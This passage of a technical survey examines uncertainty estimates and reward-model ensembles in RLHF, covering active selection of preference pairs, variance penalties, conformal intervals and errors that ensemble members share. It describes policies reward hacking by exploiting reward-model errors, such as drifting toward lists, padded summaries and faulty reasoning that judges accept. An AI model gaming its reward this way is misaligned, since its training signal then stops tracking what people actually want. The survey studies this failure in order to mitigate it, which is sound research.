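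So sharing a pretrained model does not necessarily make uncertainty estimates useless. The rule for choosing pairs also mattered. Double Thompson sampling beat infomax, which, like Gleave and Irving's variance rule, picks the pair whose predicted probability varies most. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that infomax can use labels to learn exactly how bad a poor response is, which doesn't help find the best one. All the labels came from a larger reward model that followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so these simulated judges were more regular than real people.

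### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine ways to choose response pairs, using about 60,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. Thirty open models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each responded to every prompt. An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen 4-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. The average of the 20 scores was the reward estimate, and their standard deviation was the uncertainty. After every 64 prompts, the team trained the ensemble again with the new labels.

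The uncertainties in the scores set a lower and an upper limit on each preference probability. Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, each with an uncertainty of 0.5. The margin then lies between 0 and 2, so the probability that A is preferred lies between 0.50 and 0.88. If responses C and D score 4 and 0 with the same uncertainties, the range is 0.95 to 0.99. InfoMax chooses the pair with the widest range, which is A and B. DeltaUCB, one of two new rules, chooses the pair with the highest upper limit, which is C and D.

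The other new rule is double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS). It draws a random score for each response from within that response's range and picks the response with the highest score, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. The next table compares the rules by the results of training the same 8-billion-parameter language model on the data each rule produced. A judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and the gap is the difference between the average scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The policy column shows the average gain on four benchmarks after DPO, and the last column shows the gain on RewardBench 2 for a separately trained reward model. Both gains are in percentage points.

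| Rule | Pair it selects | Gap | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses and one of the other three | 0.94 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | The judge's best and worst of all 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from a large and a tiny Qwen model | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain preference probability | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
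| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may be the best | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst case and its toughest rival | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | One that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest possible advantage | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. MaxMin gave similar results but required the judge to score all 30 responses to each prompt. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the complete dataset without active selection.

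These savings are evidence for choosing pairs with a large difference in quality rather than pairs where the ensemble is uncertain. The four rules with the largest gaps produced the four best policies. DeltaQwen produced the best one, and it needs no ensemble or labels because it assumes that the larger model's response is better. InfoMax, which relies only on uncertainty, produced a worse policy than random choice. It mostly picked responses from small, old models, whose quality was erratic and hard to predict. None of the nine rules picks the responses with the highest and lowest average scores while ignoring uncertainty. Testing such a rule would show whether the uncertainty estimates in DRTS and DeltaUCB add anything.

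The last column compares InfoMax with random choice, which is more relevant to Gleave and Irving's question of whether uncertainty shows which labels will improve the reward model. On UltraFeedback prompts, InfoMax was ahead by 1.9 points, just below the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as a real difference. It was ahead by 2.1 and 3.1 points on two other sets of prompts, and behind by 5.4 on the largest set. These results are at best weak support for labelling the most uncertain pairs.

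The new rules' reward model results are also less secure than the table suggests. When the team repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gain on RewardBench 2 was 28.2 points instead of 33.9 for DeltaUCB, and 27.7 instead of 31.2 for DRTS. Both are close to the 27.8 for random choice. The team tuned the ensemble's settings on the same benchmarks it reports, which may have inflated the original figures. The policy gains held up better, at 10.1 and 11.4 points. A language model supplied all the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how many human labels these rules would save.

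Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice here, although it was the best rule for Dwaracherla and colleagues. They used the labels to train a reward model that picked the best of many responses from one language model, which requires fine distinctions among good responses. The labels here were used for DPO, which learns from the contrast within each pair, and two excellent responses provide little contrast.

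### Random choice in other recent tests

The benefit of active selection also depends on which responses are available. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on pairs of responses that the current policy had just written. Their rule first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest margin according to the policy's own implicit reward. This improved win rate little or not at all over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

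Responses from one policy probably differ much less in quality than those from the 30 models of very different sizes in ActiveUltraFeedback, so a preference for large margins may not select the kind of pair that worked there. Melikidze and colleagues found that DRTS did substantially worse when they restricted it to responses from the 15 largest models, while a pool of the five largest and five smallest remained competitive with the full 30. Oh and colleagues' rule doesn't measure disagreement among reward models, so its failure is weak evidence about ensembles. The rule did help in one setting, where random selection sometimes ruined the general abilities of a 2-billion-parameter policy and active selection prevented this. Oh and colleagues tested policies of up to 7 billion parameters.

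The largest claimed reduction in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), another DeepMind study. Its method used an ensemble of small networks to help choose pairs, and with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched a standard method trained on 200,000. The standard method collects all its labels on the starting policy's responses, while the new one updates the reward model and policy after every 64 prompts and adds a small bonus to the training signal to keep the policy from collapsing. The tenfold reduction therefore combines the effects of several changes, and the fair comparison for the ensemble is the same continual updating with random pairs. The labels again came from a reward model, so nobody has yet shown a reduction this large with human annotators.

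## Lowering the reward where an ensemble disagrees

Gleave and Irving's ensemble did not help them choose pairs to label, but a developer can also use an ensemble during policy training, by lowering a response's reward when the reward models disagree about it. The developer hopes that if one model overrates a response, the others will score it lower. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for combining the models' scores into one reward. The first takes the mean, which ignores disagreement, the second takes the minimum, and the third takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, where the developer chooses λ.

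Suppose three reward models score two responses to the same prompt.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 4.0, 3.5, 0.3 |
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| Minimum | 1.90 | 0.30 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.00 | 1.26 |

The mean ranks B higher, and the other two rules rank A higher. The variance of B's scores is 2.69, so the third rule ranks A higher for any λ above about 0.22. Choosing A is right if the first two models overrate B, but it gives up the better response if the third model underrates B.

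Both cautious rules compare raw scores across models, so they depend on an additive constant in each model's scores that comparison training doesn't determine. If the third model's scores for this prompt were all 3 points higher, it would give A 4.9 and B 3.3. Its preference for A would be as strong as before, but B would score higher under both the minimum and the variance penalty. The models therefore need a common zero point, which can be approximated by subtracting each model's average score over several responses to the same prompt.

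### The test with a gold reward model

Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of people. This model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. In a second version of the data, they randomly flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. This imitation is crude because random flips affect clear cases as often as close ones.

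Each ensemble had five members, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data. They differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Gleave and Irving had suspected that such members are too alike to be useful.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three ensemble rules nevertheless beat the average single reward model. With the 44-million-parameter models, the final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with flipped ones. The mean overoptimized when labels were flipped, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not overoptimize with either set of labels.

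These percentages probably overstate the improvement, because the zero point of a gold score is set by convention. In the test with flipped labels, the gold model scored the response chosen with the variance penalty higher than the one chosen by a single reward model only 58% of the time.

In PPO without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) prevented it without a notable loss of quality. This held when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

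For example, when asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with a single reward model named the right airport but then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty avoided this repetition, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is less than 20 miles south.

The experiment also casts doubt on using a reward model's log loss on held-out pairs to predict how well it withstands optimization, an approach for which Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence. Among five single reward models that differed only in their random seeds, the one with the highest held-out loss showed no overoptimization in best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

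### Averaging, caution and finding errors

Averaging alone could improve the final policy, so a better policy doesn't prove that disagreement reveals the reward models' errors. In the earlier example of 16 equally good responses, a single reward model predicted a 71% preference for the response it scored highest, when the true figure was 50%. Averaging five such models with independent errors lowers the prediction to 60% without using their disagreement.

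The next table separates the effect of averaging from that of the penalty. It shows how often the gold model preferred the results of an ensemble to those of a single reward model, with 25% of labels flipped.

| Optimization | Reward model size | Mean | Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
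| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, most of the gain came from averaging the ensemble's rewards, and the penalty for disagreement added 0.4 to 3.6 points. In PPO, the penalty added 7 to 8 points.

The penalty could also help by keeping the policy closer to its starting point, if it lowers the reward of most of the unusual responses. A stronger KL penalty might then have the same effect without an ensemble. This can't explain the penalty's small advantage in best-of-n, where the KL divergence depends only on n. Every rule that picks the best of 12,500 responses moves the policy equally far, so the advantage must come from picking different responses. The larger advantage in PPO could come either from staying closer to the starting point or from favoring different responses.

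Coste and colleagues compared the ensemble with a stronger KL penalty in PPO. With a single reward model and flipped labels, they had to raise the coefficient to 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, 20 times the coefficient they used with the cautious rules. The resulting policy had a significantly lower gold score. This is good evidence that the ensemble does more than limit how far the policy moves from its starting point.

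The comparison with a single reward model is weaker evidence for the disagreement penalty itself, because the single model also lacked the benefit of averaging. A fairer comparison is with the ensemble's mean reward under a stronger KL penalty. In the main PPO test with flipped labels, the mean gave its best final result with a KL coefficient of 0.1, ten times what the rules that penalize disagreement needed. The disagreement penalty therefore did replace some of the KL penalty, but a better measure of its value is the gold score each method reached at the same KL divergence.

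Comparing final scores also favours methods that are safe to run for too long. Gao and colleagues found that stopping early worked as well as a KL penalty, so a single reward model might look better if training stopped when the gold score peaked. A developer without a gold model can't tell when that happens, so a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment is valuable.

With flipped labels, the variance of the members' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty. The larger increase suggests that the policy was finding responses that some members overrated. The smaller increase proves little, because the penalty trained the policy to keep the variance low.

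A penalty on disagreement can help even though disagreement and error were only weakly related on Gleave and Irving's summaries. One possible reason is that they measured the relation on ordinary pairs, while optimization selects responses with unusually high scores. A response often scores that high because a few ensemble members overrate it, so disagreement may predict error better among these responses than in a random sample.

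### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat a response's reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution. For an ensemble, each member's score is one equally likely value. They then imagine an adversary who shifts probability toward the low values to make the expected reward as small as possible, but who pays β times the KL divergence between the shifted distribution and the original. The reward that remains is

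r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the original distribution. When β is large, shifting probability is expensive, and the result approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, it approaches the minimum. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

For the example above, the formula gives these rewards.

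| β | A, exact formula | B, exact formula | B, mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.46 | 2.47 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 1.97 | 0.41 | −10.83 |

The variance penalty is a good approximation for large β and a very poor one for small β. In the last row it gives B a reward of −10.83, although no model scored B below 0.3. This happens because a normal distribution has no lowest value, but a set of three scores does.

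Hahami and colleagues suggest setting the adversary's β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, so that the developer doesn't have to choose λ. They acknowledge that β and the KL coefficient play different roles and need not be equal. Coste and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt the suggestion, because with a KL coefficient of 0.01 it would make λ equal to 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that worked well. However, the exact formula at that β would be close to the minimum, which did work well.

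The variance is also hard to estimate. With five ensemble members, the estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%, even if the scores are normally distributed. A large λ multiplies that error too.

The derivation shows how the rules are related, but it assumes an adversary, so it doesn't establish that a developer ought to penalize uncertainty. The same work also derives an opposite formula, β log E[e^(r/β)], from a Bayesian argument with no adversary. With β = 1, this formula raises B's reward from 2.60 to 3.39. The case for pessimism depends on the claim that optimization selects for overrated responses. That is an empirical matter, and Hahami and colleagues trained no models to test it.

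### A reward model that predicts its own variance

Training several reward models is expensive, so some researchers have one model predict its own uncertainty. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, built a model with 8 billion parameters that predicts a mean m and a standard deviation s for each of several qualities of a response, such as helpfulness. It learned from HelpSteer2's ratings by minimizing, for each rating R,

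log s + (R − m)² / (2s²).

If the model predicts a mean of 2 and the rating is 4, the loss is 2.00 with s = 1 and 1.19 with s = 2. The model therefore lowers its loss by predicting a large s where its mean tends to be far from the rating. A second version combines three such models and measures uncertainty by the largest gap between their rewards. In the opening example, the gap is 0.2 for A and 3.7 for B.

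Both versions were more uncertain about arithmetic problems, which Lou and colleagues used as an example of text that the model judges poorly. On held-out comparisons, accuracy was higher for responses with low uncertainty. A variant trained to match the ratings with randomly sampled scores did better on RewardBench, at 92.9% against 91.7%, but gave worse uncertainty estimates.

For policy training, the researchers used thresholds instead of subtracting a multiple of the variance. In DPO, they kept only the least uncertain half of the pairs. The resulting policy beat one trained with a reward model recommended for that starting policy, while training on all the pairs gave poor results and could make the policy worse. In PPO, they penalized only responses with uncertainty above a threshold. Without this penalty, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the starting one 60.2% of the time. Thresholds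 of 10, 30 and 50 all raised the win rate, and 50 raised it the most.

The loosest of the three thresholds gave the best result, so more caution was not always better. Caution could still explain the improvement, because an ordinary KL penalty can also be too strong. Lou and colleagues compare different thresholds but not different KL coefficients. For DPO, training on a random half of the pairs would show whether the gain came from removing the uncertain ones.

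A predicted variance also includes real disagreement among people. If half of people rate a poem 5 and the other half rate it 1, the correct prediction is a mean of 3 and a large s. A penalty on s would teach the policy to avoid the poem and write something everybody rates 3, even though the prediction has no error. Developers may want this for a general-purpose assistant, but it is a choice about whose preferences to satisfy, and it wouldn't prevent overoptimization.

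### Restricting movement toward uncertain responses

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward unchanged and vary the strength of the KL penalty. For each response, the policy receives

r − σ² log(π/π_ref),

where σ² is the variance of the response's reward estimate. Making a response more likely therefore costs more if the ensemble disagrees about it.

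They state that the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/(βσ²)) and rescales, so that it favours responses with a high ratio of reward to variance. This can't be right in general, because adding a constant to every score changes the ratios but shouldn't change the best policy. The correct factor is proportional to e^((r − c)/(βσ²)), where c is chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 1 and two responses start at 50/50 with equal rewards and variances of 1 and 4, the best policy is 74/26 in favour of the less uncertain response, whatever the shared reward. The published formula gives 50/50 if both rewards are 0 and 95/5 if both are 4.

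The method still penalizes uncertainty as intended, and the experiments used the penalty directly rather than this formula. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the new penalty, all starting from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The reward averaged the outputs of ten final layers on top of one shared reward model, and a larger reward model scored the results.

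| | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance between the 80 policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Share worse than the starting policy | 29% | 5% |

The benefit is a lower risk of a bad result, since the difference in average reward is not statistically significant. Six further tests, with larger policies and with language models as judges, showed the same pattern. Each judge gave a range of scores, training used a random score from that range, and the middle of the range counted as the true reward. The uncertainty estimates were therefore correct by construction, unlike real ones.

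A stronger KL penalty overall is a serious alternative explanation for the new method's results. Ordinary PPO had a KL coefficient of 1. The new method used the ensemble's variance as its coefficient, which was mostly above 3, so its penalty was usually at least three times as strong. A control that applied the average coefficient to every response would show whether it matters which responses the ensemble disagrees about.

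The experiment also doesn't match the theory behind it. In the theory, errors vary from one trained reward model to another, and using the variance provably lowers the risk of ending up with a policy worse than the starting one when the errors are independent and their sizes are known. In the experiment, all 80 GPT-2 policies in each group trained on the same ensemble, so the variance between them came from randomness in PPO. A stronger KL penalty would probably reduce that variance even if the ensemble's disagreement carried no information about errors.

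### Weights from prediction intervals

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use prediction intervals to decide how much each score counts. Their reward model predicts several quantiles of a response's rating, which are values the rating should fall below with given probabilities. They then use held-out data to find how many neighbouring quantile ranges they must join to cover 90% of the actual ratings. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees 90% coverage on average for new responses from the same distribution, even if the predicted quantiles are inaccurate.

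The intervals are meant for GRPO, which in its usual form also divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Pan and colleagues convert the width of each interval into a noise variance N. They subtract the average noise from the variance of the group's rewards to estimate the real variance in quality, V. Each response's adjusted reward is then

V / (V + N) × (r − average) / √V.

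The first fraction is the one in Gao and colleagues' formula for how much of a high score reflects real quality, except that each response has its own N. It moves an uncertain score toward the group average, whereas a variance penalty lowers every uncertain score, including those already below average.

In the paper's illustration, a concise, helpful answer gets a score of 8, and a long, repetitive one gets 20. The average of the group of four is 9. Ordinary GRPO turns the two scores into −0.15 and 1.66, which discourages the helpful answer and rewards the repetitive one. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 6 for the long answer and 1 for the other three. The long answer's adjusted reward falls to 0.92, but the helpful answer's is still negative, at −0.17, because the average includes the inflated score at full weight. Giving uncertain scores less weight in the average as well would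 address this.

The conversion from width to noise also appears to be wrong. Pan and colleagues divide the full width of the interval by 1.645, but a 90% interval for a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide. Their formula therefore doubles the standard deviation and makes N four times too large.

The test measured each method's error in predicting ratings for the half of the responses where its uncertainty was lowest. Of the many methods tested, the new one had the lowest error on all three datasets. The improvement over the best competitor was small on HelpSteer, where the mean squared error was 0.387 against 0.396, and large on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it was 0.013 against 0.042. The intervals therefore help to identify reliable predictions on familiar data.

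The abstract also claims less reward hacking and better policies, but the paper reports no policy training and leaves it to future work. The results don't establish that such training would succeed, because the coverage guarantee, like any recalibration, may fail once training changes the policy's responses.

### Asking people about the disagreement

Every method described so far steers the policy away from uncertain responses and leaves the reward models unchanged. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) instead search for pairs on which the models disagree, so that people can label those pairs and the developer can correct the models.

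Two language models play a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The first model writes a response to a prompt. Given that response, the second writes an alternative that makes the ensemble disagree as much as possible about which of the two is better. The first model learns to write responses that make this difficult, so the second doesn't face the same weak opponent throughout training. KL penalties keep both models close to their starting points.

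Disagreement is measured by the variance of the members' preference probabilities. In the opening example, the three models give A a 12%, 20% and 83% chance of being preferred to B, so this pair would be worth labelling. A variance penalty would lower B's reward without showing whether B is the better response. Using probabilities also helps because the free constant in each model's rewards cancels.

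Formenti and colleagues count a pair as a real error if the ensemble's average prediction favours the wrong response and the true preference is clear. In small experiments with a simulated judge, disagreement was informative about prediction error. The trained models also produced more pairs with both high disagreement and the wrong predicted winner than their starting versions did. These results are more direct evidence that disagreement can reveal errors than a better final policy would be, because they come from comparing the ensemble's predictions with the judge's preferences. Formenti and colleagues note that the link between disagreement and error is only heuristic, since members can disagree while their average is right, or agree on the wrong response.

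## Twenty-five reward models that share their errors

When every member of an ensemble prefers the same wrong response, penalising disagreement or searching for disputed pairs won't reveal the mistake. Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members made the same mistakes because they all started from the same pretrained language model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) built ensembles whose members were pretrained separately and compared them with the usual kind, whose members share one pretrained model.

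### Five pretraining runs, each fine-tuned five times

Researchers pretrained Google's language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text the model learned from. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

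Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one from the OpenAI project's summaries of Reddit posts and the other from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The third was factual consistency in summaries of news articles. Its reward model learned from labelled examples to predict whether a text supports a statement, and the reward was how well the article supported the summary. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the 25 models' accuracy on familiar data.

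| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

Two models that are each right on 71.4% of pairs could agree on every pair or disagree on as many as 57% of them, so a developer can't tell from these figures alone whether the 25 models are interchangeable.

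### What optimization revealed

When two of the largest reward models each picked the best of 16 Reddit summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 40% of the time if they came from different runs. For helpfulness, the figures were 55% and 44%. Random picks would agree about 6% of the time. At all three sizes, models from different runs chose different responses more than half the time.

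Choosing different responses may matter little if the top few are almost equally good. Models from different runs also disagreed 22% of the time on the better of two responses, and it is harder to agree on the best of 16.

When a reward model chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its picks 2.21 points above an average summary. Other models from the same pretraining run scored those picks 1.96 points above average, and models from other runs scored them 1.68 points above. Some of the drop from 2.21 occurs because the choosing model favors summaries it happens to overrate, as in the earlier example of 16 equally good responses. That can't explain the difference between 1.96 and 1.68, because none of those models took part in the choice. Models from the same run seem to have inherited some of the same errors from pretraining.

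During reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, the team sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 steps and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for pairs from different pretraining runs. Part of the fall could be due to the policy's five summaries becoming more alike.

Eisenstein and colleagues call the problem underspecification: the training data fit several different reward functions about equally well. Suppose that in nearly all the human comparisons, the better summary is both longer and more accurate. One reward model could learn to score length and another to score accuracy, and both would do well on held-out pairs. If a policy then starts writing long, inaccurate summaries, the two models will score them very differently. The comparisons can't determine which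 model is right, so what the policy is rewarded for depends on the random seed. Labelling more ordinary summaries wouldn't help much, because the developer needs comparisons in which the longer summary is less accurate.

### Constants that change the ensemble's choice

Comparison training lets a model add any constant to all its scores for a prompt, so the team had to account for this constant before combining scores across models. In the example below, the first two models prefer response A by 2 points, and the third prefers B by 2 points. The last two rows add 3 to both of model 1's scores and subtract 3 from both of model 2's, which changes no preference probability.

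| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.33 | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.33 | −1 | −1 |
| A, new constants | 4 | −2 | −1 | 0.33 | −1 | −2 |
| B, new constants | 2 | −4 | 1 | −0.33 | 1 | −4 |

The median favours A at first and B afterwards, because model 3 is now in the middle for both responses. The minimum goes from a tie to favouring A, because model 2 now always has the lowest score. In both cases an arbitrary constant determines which model's score is used. The constants don't change which response the mean favours, since they shift it by the same amount for every response to the prompt.

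To fix the constants, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss for each pair:

η(r⁺ + r⁻)²,

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and η is 0.01. The log loss depends only on the difference between the scores and the new term only on their sum. For a single pair, the term therefore places the two scores at equal distances above and below zero without changing the margin. This would restore the first two rows of the table. When a prompt has several overlapping pairs, the sums can't all be zero unless the margins shrink, so η has to be small. The term also acts only on training prompts, and the members' zero points could still drift apart on new ones.

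The factuality models have no free constant because they learn a label for each summary. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead avoids the problem with a model that takes both responses together and outputs the margin directly.

### Separate pretraining against separate fine-tuning

Each ensemble had five members, which differed either in their pretraining seeds or only in their fine-tuning seeds. The ensembles used the mean score to choose among 64 Reddit summaries or 32 dialogue responses. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model preferred the chosen response to one from the starting policy.

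| Task | Parameters | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

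Separate pretraining gave the best result in every row, which supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion. The experiment doesn't fully test their explanation, because it didn't measure whether disagreement predicts error better in these ensembles. Separate pretraining also takes a lot of compute. On Reddit summaries, one model with 3 billion parameters did as well as five separately pretrained models with 770 million each, which have more parameters in total.

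Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean made little difference. For the largest separately pretrained models, it gave 89.5% on Reddit summaries, compared with 90.0% for the mean alone. The improvement over single models therefore came mostly from averaging.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy further, and in that setting the ensembles only delayed overoptimization. The next table shows the average score the larger reward model gave to helpfulness policies trained with the smallest reward models.

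| KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Quality still fell with the separately pretrained ensemble, but only after the policy had moved further. With separately pretrained ensembles of the larger reward models, quality did not fall over the coefficients tested.

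The T5 judge in these tests had trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their mistakes. The team therefore asked PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen that data, to compare responses too. PaLM 2 also preferred the responses obtained with ensembles to those obtained with single reward models, but its win rates showed more overoptimization during reinforcement learning, as one would expect if the T5 judge overrated some of the same responses as the reward models.

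Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, reduced the compute that ensembles need by having members share everything except a final linear layer. A policy trained on the minimum score from three such layers did about as well, as judged by a gold model, as one trained with three full reward models. This is consistent with the Google result, because the full reward models also shared their pretraining. The comparison shows that separate copies of one pretrained model may add little, but it doesn't test the effect of separate pretraining. In a calibration check, predictions based on the minimum were underconfident at high levels of certainty, as expected from a deliberately pessimistic score.

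### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which the trained policies' responses had become very different from the preference data. Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models prevented none of them.

On the helpfulness task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In the data, lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so people showed no overall preference for them. Yet the reward models had apparently learned to value something that lists tend to have.

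Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. Preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than rejected ones and contained slightly more copied text. The reward models had learned these real but weak preferences, and the policy greatly exaggerated them.

When policies were trained for factual consistency, their news summaries rapidly became shorter and contained a smaller share of numbers, both with the ensemble and with every member. Leaving out details improves accuracy because each detail is a chance to make a mistake. If an article supports each detail in a summary with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, a summary with six details is entirely accurate 74% of the time, and one with two details is accurate 90% of the time. The short summaries may well have been more accurate, as the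 reward models predicted. But the reward didn't measure whether a summary was informative, and adding more models trained for the same purpose can't correct that. This may also explain why ensembles helped little on this task.

No people judged these responses, and a response can differ from the training data without being bad. Some readers may like lists or longer summaries. PaLM 2's falling win rates suggest that the overall change was harmful, but they don't show how much each habit contributed.

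### Why agreement is not evidence of reliability

If all five members of an ensemble give a high score to a response formatted as a list, they may have recognized a good answer, or they may all overrate lists. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that the scores alone are not enough to tell which. The scores would be the same if the response's true quality were one point higher and every model's error were one point lower. Telling the two cases apart requires either outside evidence, such as human labels or an answer key, or an extra assumption about the errors.

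Their formulas also show how misleading agreement can be. With c for the error that all J models share and u for each model's own error,

error variance of the mean score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. The table compares two five-model ensembles in which each model has an error variance of 1.

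| Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The second ensemble has a tenth of the first's disagreement but more than four times its error variance. Its five models are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. A penalty for disagreement would lower the second ensemble's scores less, even though they are less reliable.

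In their tests on real models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another model's scores, and that model's mistakes look like errors shared by all four. A second test used mathematics problems with known answers, each with 32 candidate solutions. About 37% of the problems had a correct solution among the 32, and choosing by the average score of five models found one for 10% of the problems. This was still slightly better than using a single model. The test was hard because the solutions came from a very small language model that was rarely right.

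Training makes the problem worse because a policy can learn to exploit errors that the members share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports this for a policy trained on mathematics problems with several language models as judges. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the judges' combined reward kept rising. The policy had found faulty patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

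### Distance from familiar responses

Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. If all the reward models have learned that 50-word summaries beat 30-word ones, they may all score a 200-word summary higher still, even though none was trained on summaries that long. The team therefore recommends methods that explicitly represent how far a response is from the preference data.

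One such method is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It constrains the network's layers so that inputs far apart in meaning or wording stay far apart inside the network, and its output layer gives a variance that grows with distance from the training examples. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that need only one model, but notes that it misses the uncertainty between different solutions that training could have reached. The 25 reward models revealed this kind of uncertainty, so SNGP cannot fully replace an ensemble.

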